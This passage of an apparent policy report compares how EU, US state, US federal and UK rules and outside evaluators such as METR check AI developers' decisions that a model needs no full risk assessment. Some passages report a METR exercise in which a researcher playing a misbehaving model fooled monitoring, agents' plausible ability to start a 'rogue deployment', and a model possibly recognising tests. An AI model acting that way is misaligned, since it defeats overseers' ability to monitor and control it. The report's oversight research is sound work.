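|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Models with "high impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer | Its arguments to the Commission if the model is above the threshold; otherwise nothing | Yes |
| EU, high-risk systems | AI systems for listed sensitive uses, from December 2027 | Company that supplies the system | A short public register entry; its full reasoning if an authority asks | Yes |
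| California | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only to large developers | Developer | Its general method, but no notice of each "no" | No express power; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| US executive order | Models above a classified threshold for hacking ability | NSA Director | Nothing | The NSA makes its own finding, but the developer can refuse access |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute | Developer | Nothing | No |

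### The EU presumes that large models are covered

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model falls under these rules if it has "high impact capabilities". Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model is presumed to have them if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold.

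A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, the developer can use the notification to argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's guidelines let the developer base this argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). For example, a developer might show that it trained its model inefficiently and that the model is no more capable than others well below the threshold.

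If the developer does not support its argument well enough, the Commission must reject it and the rules continue to apply. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer, and a model stays under supervision in Europe when the evidence is inconclusive. Google's reassessment rule tends to leave a new version unassessed in that situation.

Below the threshold, the Act still applies if the model has high-impact capabilities, but a developer that concludes its model lacks them sends the Commission nothing. The Commission can designate the model anyway, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, which lets outsiders notice that a model is missing but does not explain why.

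These unseen decisions could become more common. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the EU's guidance for these developers wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the rules. They doubted that the compute threshold would suit this purpose for long. As training gets cheaper and more companies cross 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission may want to raise the threshold. It can do so unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. A higher threshold would spare developers of ordinary models some unnecessary paperwork, but developers of models between the old and new thresholds would no longer have to report a negative determination to the Commission or defend it.

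### A lighter path for models similar to assessed ones

Once the rules apply to a model, the developer's next opportunity to make a negative determination is at reassessment. The main guidance on this is in the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the Code gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

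The Code sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause large-scale harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, although the developer can disregard small gains that add no material risk. The developer must also know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk. The reference model must have completed the Code's full process with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The second option is weaker because it lets a developer rely on an older model that nobody assessed under the Code.

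Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers based mainly on the Code, a developer repeats the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, unless they qualify as similarly safe or safer. It also does not have to give independent external evaluators access to models that qualify. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and its report on such a model either. The exemption therefore removes two ways outsiders might discover that the comparison was wrong.

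The Code's test is stricter than Google's own, which does not require any benchmark score to stay level. If programming benchmarks count as relevant to hacking, Google could use the Code's lighter path for Gemini 3.8 Flash only by arguing that the model's nine-point gain adds no material risk. But the Code leaves the developer to judge which benchmarks are relevant and which gains are material, so the test's effect depends largely on how closely the Commission examines those judgements.

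#### New versions of the same model

A developer may not need the lighter path if it can treat a new version as part of a model it has already assessed. Under Commission guidelines that METR quotes, anything the developer builds from the same large pre-training run belongs to the same model's lifecycle. Later versions therefore stay under the EU rules, and a developer cannot escape them by presenting a fine-tuned version as a small new model. Google groups versions in nearly the same way in its framework, but uses the grouping to excuse later versions from an automatic full assessment.

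The developer then has to decide whether the new version is a material change. METR's template requires a full assessment whenever a model's capabilities, or the assumptions behind the last risk decision, change materially. To detect these changes, the developer runs lighter tests at set points, such as after each phase of post-training, before giving the model new tools, and at each doubling of effective compute. Anthropic's old rule required a fourfold gain. Under METR's template, a doubling triggers only the lighter tests and does not by itself require experts to reassess the model. METR does not present the template as an ideal framework, or even as one that necessarily complies with the Code.

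### Power to demand evidence and test models

Until August 2026, the Commission could not enforce these rules against developers. It now has three powers, which Martino Lena (2026) describes briefly in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

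The Commission can check a developer's capability decision without first settling what the developer's own thresholds mean. For example, OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical in cybersecurity. The Commission cannot change that label, because it comes from OpenAI's framework. But if the Commission's own evaluation raised serious concerns, it could still ask OpenAI to reduce the risk or restrict the model.

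The AI Office can evaluate a model's compliance if the documents prove insufficient, and it can investigate systemic risks in models already classified as posing them. If a developer has decided that its model does not belong in that class, the Commission would probably have to obtain the documents or designate the model before the AI Office could use either power. A sceptical regulator can therefore get an independent test of a model after a negative determination it has not seen, but it needs some reason to start the process.

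The Commission has apparently not yet publicly used these powers to challenge a negative determination. The powers are only a few months old, so this is weak evidence of reluctance. Testing a frontier model properly takes expert staff and substantial computing power, and if the AI Office's elicitation is as weak as the developer's, it would miss the same abilities. In its 2026 amendments to the Act, described below, the EU urges the Commission to give the office enough permanent technical experts.

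Martino Lena thinks access alone would not be enough, because the Code specifies the stages at which a developer must disclose information but largely lets the developer decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Her example is Astra, whose reasoning had become harder for OpenAI to monitor reliably. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment, meaning how well its goals match its developers' intentions, as the main safeguard. OpenAI disclosed the problem, but the Code did not require it to present the release as a choice between acceptable and unacceptable risks.

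Her objection applies more to what developers volunteer than to what the Commission can find out. Article 91 lets officials ask follow-up questions, including why a developer stopped testing or which result would have changed its conclusion. They are more likely to ask if the first report shows a debatable choice.

The Act applies less clearly to internal models, because it mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market. It may not cover a model that only the developer's staff use, such as the unnamed OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face breach.

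### High-risk systems and the shrinking register entry

The AI Act also regulates AI systems by how people use them. An annex lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and the Act treats systems for these uses as high-risk by default. The company that supplies a system (the "provider") can declare it an exception. These systems are often much less capable than frontier models, but this is the EU's most explicit procedure for recording and reopening a company's negative determination.

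The European Commission's *Article 6* allows the exception if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets one of four conditions. The system may:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
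- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A tool that converts job applications into a standard format could qualify under the first condition, unless it profiles the applicants. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

The provider must write down its assessment before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database, and hand over the assessment if a national authority asks. The duty to register makes this rule stricter than the US rule on changes to medical devices.

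#### What the 2026 Omnibus removed

In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The Parliament and the Council kept the duty but simplified the entry, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing on the negotiations. The preamble to the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but describes the simpler form as more proportionate.

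The law deletes two of the nine items in the original entry: a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and the list of EU countries in which the system was available. The provider must still state which of the four conditions it relies on and what the system is for.

The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a European digital rights group, welcomes the decision to keep the register but warns that the missing information will make systems hard to track across countries. Losing the summary of grounds is probably the greater problem for anyone checking a negative determination, because a public entry could now state that a recruitment tool performs a narrow procedural task without explaining why the provider thinks so. Authorities can still request the full assessment, which journalists and job applicants cannot do.

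The change also moves EU law on AI away from EU law on environmental screening, which requires authorities to publish their main reasons for a negative determination. Requiring less of an AI provider has some justification, since a small company may supply many minor tools and a summary may reveal little. But a short summary takes little work to write once the company has completed the full assessment, which it must still do.

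#### Reopening a provider's decision

National authorities in the EU can overturn a provider's declaration that its AI system is not high-risk. Under *Article 80* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), an authority that has "sufficient reason" to consider a system high-risk must evaluate it. If the authority disagrees with the provider, it must require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and correct the problem by a deadline. A provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

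A provider that made an honest mistake can therefore avoid a fine by correcting it in time. This is fair to companies that find the conditions hard to apply, but a company that carelessly answers "no" also faces little penalty if nobody notices for a year. Article 80 lets authorities use the register for checks, so they could examine a random sample rather than only wait for complaints. The shorter entries give them less information when they choose which files to request.

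The Omnibus moves some of this work to the AI Office, which will supervise many of the systems companies build on their own general-purpose models. If OpenAI turned one of its models into a recruitment tool, for example, a national authority would generally have to ask the office to act. The office would have four months to tell the authority whether it intended to act, and would have to explain a refusal.

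The Omnibus postponed the classification rules for the listed uses until 2 December 2027, so regulators will have few or no declarations to reopen under Article 80 before then.

### State laws that enforce the developer's own rules

California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it defines its capability thresholds, how it determines whether a model has reached them, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to require new public disclosures.

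Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. The developer must also publish its own test for deciding when a modified model needs reassessment. If it applies that test and decides that an update is not substantial, the law does not require it to announce or explain the decision.

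Large developers must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This requirement may cover models that the EU's rules miss. But a developer that has decided an internal model needs no assessment may have nothing to summarise.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies whose largest training runs can cost far more. The law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that makes an honest and reasonable mistake about what a model can do does not violate this ban.

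*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends the basic design of SB 53. It argues that AI changes so fast that detailed rules could soon be out of date, and that companies hold much of the relevant expertise. The law therefore leaves companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report acknowledges that California still has to settle how detailed frameworks should be and which companies should be subject to them, and that it needs a stronger system of evaluation. For negative determinations, stronger evaluation is the most important of these, because SB 53 gives state officials no power comparable to the Commission's to test a model.

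New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. An auditor could find a breach without waiting for a whistleblower or a watchdog group. But an auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its framework will pass a weak screen that staff applied faithfully.

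### Why a vague framework is hard to enforce

To show that a company broke its framework, California's attorney general must first show what the framework required. Suppose it required a full assessment whenever a new model scored at least five points higher than its baseline on a named programming test. If a model scored nine points higher and the company skipped the assessment, the attorney general could prove the violation with just the two test scores.

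A case under Google's actual rule would be much harder to prove. The attorney general would have to show that a gain was "material" and that Google believed it might undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks. The best evidence on both points would be in Google's files, and Google's experts would know the model far better than the state's. Even a judge who thought Google had made a poor decision might find that the framework allowed the decision.

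The developer can also explain what an unclear rule in its framework meant after someone accuses it of a breach, as OpenAI did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 also lets it change the rule for the future, as long as it publishes the amended framework and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

These rules give developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. A developer that promises to apply a definite test runs more legal risk than one that promises to use good judgement, because the attorney general can more easily prove a breach. In February 2026, the month after SB 53's duties took effect, Anthropic replaced its earlier screening system. The test in its current policy is whether a model is "significantly more capable", which is harder to enforce than the fourfold threshold in its 2025 policy. The timing does not show that SB 53 caused the change, since Anthropic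 had reasons for wanting flexibility long before the law existed.

A vague standard can still be enforced. Courts routinely decide whether conduct was "reasonable", and their rulings gradually make the meaning of such words clearer. But this requires cases, and only the attorney general can bring them under SB 53. Internal records could also help. If staff described a gain as material in an email and the company told the public otherwise, the attorney general would have good evidence of a misleading statement. Such evidence is more likely to come out because SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations.

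The more definite parts of a framework remain enforceable. If Anthropic missed the deadline for a Risk Report, for example, the attorney general would only have to compare dates to show the violation.

### A classified test in Washington

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the National Security Agency (NSA) a direct role in screening. Press accounts reported that the NSA would use a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models", and the order's text in the Federal Register largely confirms this. The order directs several agencies to develop a classified process for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold for the designation. The NSA Director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials.

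Read strictly, that phrase refers to the threshold, and the order is less explicit about who decides on each model. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* interprets it as giving the Director the final decision on individual models too. Under either reading, the government, not the developer, decides whether a model exceeds the threshold. This is an advantage over the state laws because the NSA does not profit from a negative determination, and a developer cannot easily train a model to do well or badly on a test it has never seen.

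The rest of the order is voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building meets the designation. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licensing or approval system for new models, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

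Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objects that only the second step is voluntary. He wrote that the NSA assigns the label through a "classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order does not require a developer's consent to the label, but the NSA needs access to an unreleased model to test it, so a developer that refuses to cooperate can probably delay a finding until release.

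A developer's own negative determination therefore has no legal standing under the order, but the developer doesn't have to disclose it or submit it for review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to participate, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Because the order's threshold is based on cyber capabilities, it would also miss a model that could help build a biological weapon but is poor at hacking.

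Developers may find it harder to refuse to cooperate than the text of the executive order suggests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the first two months of the process, when the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, thinks companies have probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The executive order does not grant that power, but a developer deciding whether to cooperate would presumably take it into account.

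#### The dispute over secrecy

De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably review models before release and keep some technical details secret, but she objects that nobody outside can tell how the review works. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that lead to designation and the standard of evidence. She also wants developers to get written reasons and be able to appeal to another authority. Each year, she wants the public to be told how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

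Her best example is export control. For decades, the American government has published technical thresholds for products such as encryption software and computer chips, so that companies can work out whether the rules apply to them, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. AI review could work the same way, with a public screen based on compute or capabilities and secret tests for the models the screen selects.

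The White House discussed its framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details. A Semafor columnist argues that the process is mainly meant to give the government early warning of what new models can do. He says this knowledge could be valuable for both cyberattack and defence, so a government would want to keep it private. He also doubts that officials have much of a method to hide yet, because the science of evaluating these models is still young. On this view, outsiders who expect the review to certify that a model is safe misunderstand its purpose.

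This reply is a convincing reason to keep the test questions and the weaknesses officials discover secret, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers prepare for the test. But the reply does little to justify hiding how many models the government examined or designated. If the NSA never designated a model, outsiders could not tell whether its threshold was too high, the models were weak or developers had not taken part.

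Secrecy could also make a "no" look more reassuring than it should. De Mooy expects companies to be able to tell the public that their models completed the government's review, but customers would not know what the NSA had tested or how close the model had come to the threshold. Semafor also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. If so, a model like Gemini 3.8 Flash might never be reviewed, even though its predecessor had reached Google's alert threshold for cybersecurity.

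### Consent in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI, so the law does not require a developer to notify anyone of a negative determination, explain it or submit the model for testing. The government's AI Security Institute has considerable expertise, as its work on token budgets shows, but it has no legal power to make a developer cooperate.

The institute can test a released model as any customer could, but that may not be enough to check a capability decision. A released model often refuses dangerous requests, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have carried them out. To find out what a determined attacker might achieve, testers may need a version without safeguards, which only the developer can provide, and they generally want it before release. Martino Lena reports that in 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute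 access. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators.

Martino Lena accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but argues that the public should not have to depend on a company's good faith for oversight. One advantage of voluntary access is that developers may share more with technical experts who cannot fine them. But a developer can withhold the models it is least certain about, and the institute has to consider whether harsh public criticism would lose it access to the next one. If the institute's experts concluded that a developer's negative determination was wrong, they could tell the company, warn ministers or publish their results, but they could not order a full assessment or stop the release.

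## How well do outside reviewers check a developer's determination?

Few outsiders have a legal right to inspect an AI developer, so most outside checks happen because the developer agreed to them. Reviewers find different mistakes depending on whether they test the model again, examine the developer's reasoning and evidence, or audit the developer's compliance with its own framework.

Only new testing can directly show that a developer's decision not to reassess a model was factually wrong. If Google had been wrong to decide that Gemini 3.8 Flash needed no new full assessment, an outside tester with an unrestricted copy of the model could run the expert trials that Google skipped, and might find it far more useful to a hacker than 3.7 Flash. But the tester needs access to the right model, and a developer that sees no need to assess a model has little reason to offer it.

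A reviewer who read Google's reasoning could find the evidence too weak to support the decision, though the decision might still be right, as Meta's was when it relied on badly run tests. An auditor could check whether Google compared the new model with the correct baseline and whether the right people approved the result, but would have trouble proving that Google broke a rule that depends on a word like "material". Unlike the other reviewers, an auditor could also ask for a list of every version the company released or used internally, and so find decisions that nobody outside knew about and versions that nobody had screened.

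### METR's review of a "no"

METR, the independent evaluator, has published the most detailed outside review of a negative determination. It covers Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, although its policy required that kind of analysis only for models over the threshold.

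METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the evidence for the determination. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

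Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. It had counted one of the five as a "no" even though that person had never directly answered the question.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed these employees hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. However, Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, so the follow-ups could only reduce the number of worrying answers. The wording may also have influenced the answers, because the table containing the key question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

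METR also objected to the argument itself, because ruling out full automation would not rule out a dangerous acceleration in progress. If AI systems ran all the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the research direction.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating any dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in March, when it reviewed the sabotage report and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It worried that the model might have recognised some alignment tests as tests, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks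 without a major incident.

That reassurance was available only because the review came late. METR began its official review of the research section on 6 March and published it on 8 May. A reviewer advising before the release would have had no public record to rely on, and a model that only staff use never has one. By May the review was also partly out of date, because it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model.

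Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and asked readers to rely on the original. This was good practice, because otherwise the developer could have fixed the miscounted answer and left no trace of the mistake.

An earlier pilot came closer to testing a reassessment rule. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its low-risk finding for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a stated scope. An external reviewer can examine such a scope before the developer uses it to skip a full assessment of a new model. This takes the reviewer far less time than examining each later decision to skip one, but somebody still has to check that the new model falls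 within the scope.

### When Anthropic must ask for a review

Anthropic's policy did not require it to commission these reviews. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic must get an external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

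A developer that finds a model does not meet that threshold therefore has no duty to have an outsider check the finding. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews and that it is treating them as an experiment, so it makes some sense to reserve scarce reviewers for the most capable models. But if the developer's finding were wrong, the rule would also remove the check most likely to reveal the error.

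Version 3.2, from April 2026, partly closed this gap. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 keeps both powers and makes clear that the Trust can ask for a review of only some sections. The Trust does not have to wait for a model to cross a threshold, so it could send a negative determination to an outside expert. The review can be private, however, so the public might never learn what the expert thought.

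The Trust's power is also limited to Risk Reports. If Anthropic decided that a new release was not "significantly more capable" than earlier models, an external reviewer would not see the evidence until the model appeared in the next report.

When a review is required, Anthropic must send the report to a reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust. It asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continuing to work with it and similar companies.

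Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. Under the policy, this audit will not address "substantive outcomes", so the auditor would probably not question the judgement that a model was only slightly better than the last.

### The threshold Anthropic may have crossed

In August 2026 Anthropic again judged the risk from automated research to be low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, says Anthropic made this judgment with "noticeably less conviction" than before, partly because its best task-based tests had saturated. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

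METR then made its own measurement. Anthropic gave it internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview staff. METR published the results on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The figure comes from an index that combines benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR also concluded that, as of October, AI had caused most of the acceleration.

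Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the rate of progress can count as crossing the research threshold if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the report as her colleagues' work, wrote that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and adds that the result should have surprised nobody.

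This does not prove that the August determination was wrong. METR's range includes values below two, and its data include models that Anthropic finished training after the report came out. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress the company had seen without much help from AI. Some of METR's supporting evidence was also weak. In informal polls and interviews, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR had warned in May that people judge such things badly. Still, METR probably came closer here than in any earlier review to contradicting a developer's "no" with its own measurements.

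Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and if it accepts that it has, the first condition for compulsory external review will be met. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

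Outsiders cannot fully check METR's work either. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration, and that METR's team disagreed on some points. McCandlish conceded that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That argument is serious, and it applies to most evidence about how a developer improves its models. It is also a good reason to let several independent reviewers see the full version, since the public cannot.

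### Which models reach the testers

Retesting can correct a wrong determination only if the tester has access to the model. METR lists 15 reports on its model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026 and marks 12 as partnerships with developers. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which Chinese companies had released for anyone to download. The list includes neither GPT-4.1 nor any Gemini Flash model, so METR's published evaluations did not check the best-known decisions to skip a full assessment.

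A developer can also limit what an outside tester learns. METR's confidence in its results for GPT-5 came partly from OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The checklist helps because it commits the company to specific statements, but METR still took OpenAI's word for some of the facts it needed.

Government institutes have worked on similar terms. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and the American institute later tested GPT-5.3-Codex. The developer provided the model in each case. These tests can help check a capability decision, since officials may find an ability that the company's staff missed. They are much less useful for checking a reassessment decision, because a company that considers an update routine is unlikely to submit it.

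METR avoided part of this problem in its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. It asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for access to their most capable internal models and for non-public information about how staff used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

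Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic and played a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring systems with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

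An exercise like this does not depend on a model being released or on the developer's view of which models matter. If METR had run it in July, it could have covered the unnamed OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face breach. It would be less likely to catch an error about a smaller model, since METR looked at the strongest ones. It also examined loss of control rather than weapons, and the companies joined voluntarily.

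### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House accord. Their pledges included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That phrase could cover anything from a short test of one model to an inspection of the whole company.

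The two promises have turned out differently. Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on 15 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, which Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
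| METR (six people) | Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Narrow scope; needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial tests and whether models behave as intended | Early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
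| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce (six weeks) | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
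| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic is the most promising for checking negative determinations. Its staff have nearly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, so they should be able to learn why a model did not get a full assessment. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. METR can publicly object to redactions it considers excessive, without revealing the redacted text. SecureBio may be better qualified to judge a negative determination on biological weapons, but it can publish only with Anthropic's approval.

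OpenAI's arrangements are much less suited to reviewing such determinations. They cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. As Mowshowitz points out, none of the four evaluators is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so nobody in the programme would examine a decision that a model fell outside the Preparedness Framework.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction would matter a great deal in a review of negative determinations, because a company may never have written down why it skipped an assessment, leaving the people who made the decision as the only source.

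Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge, because the pilots are short and the evaluators can't read internal Slack messages or speak freely to staff. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same complaint. They have an obvious grievance, but they had also worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face investigation and knew what such reviews need. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Both sides could be right, because the accord requires much less than Altman promised.

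### Money, access and what reports leave out

An evaluator can depend on a developer in several ways. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Its findings may still be accurate, but an embarrassing report could cost it more than the evaluation fee.

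METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and relies on donors, but it accepts model access and free usage from developers, which it needs for both research and evaluations. A developer that disliked a report could offer less access the next time, so refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on METR. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

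Readers often lack the information to judge such pressures. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and kind of access to the model. They propose a standard six-part statement covering who the auditors were, what they examined, their methods, their access and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work.

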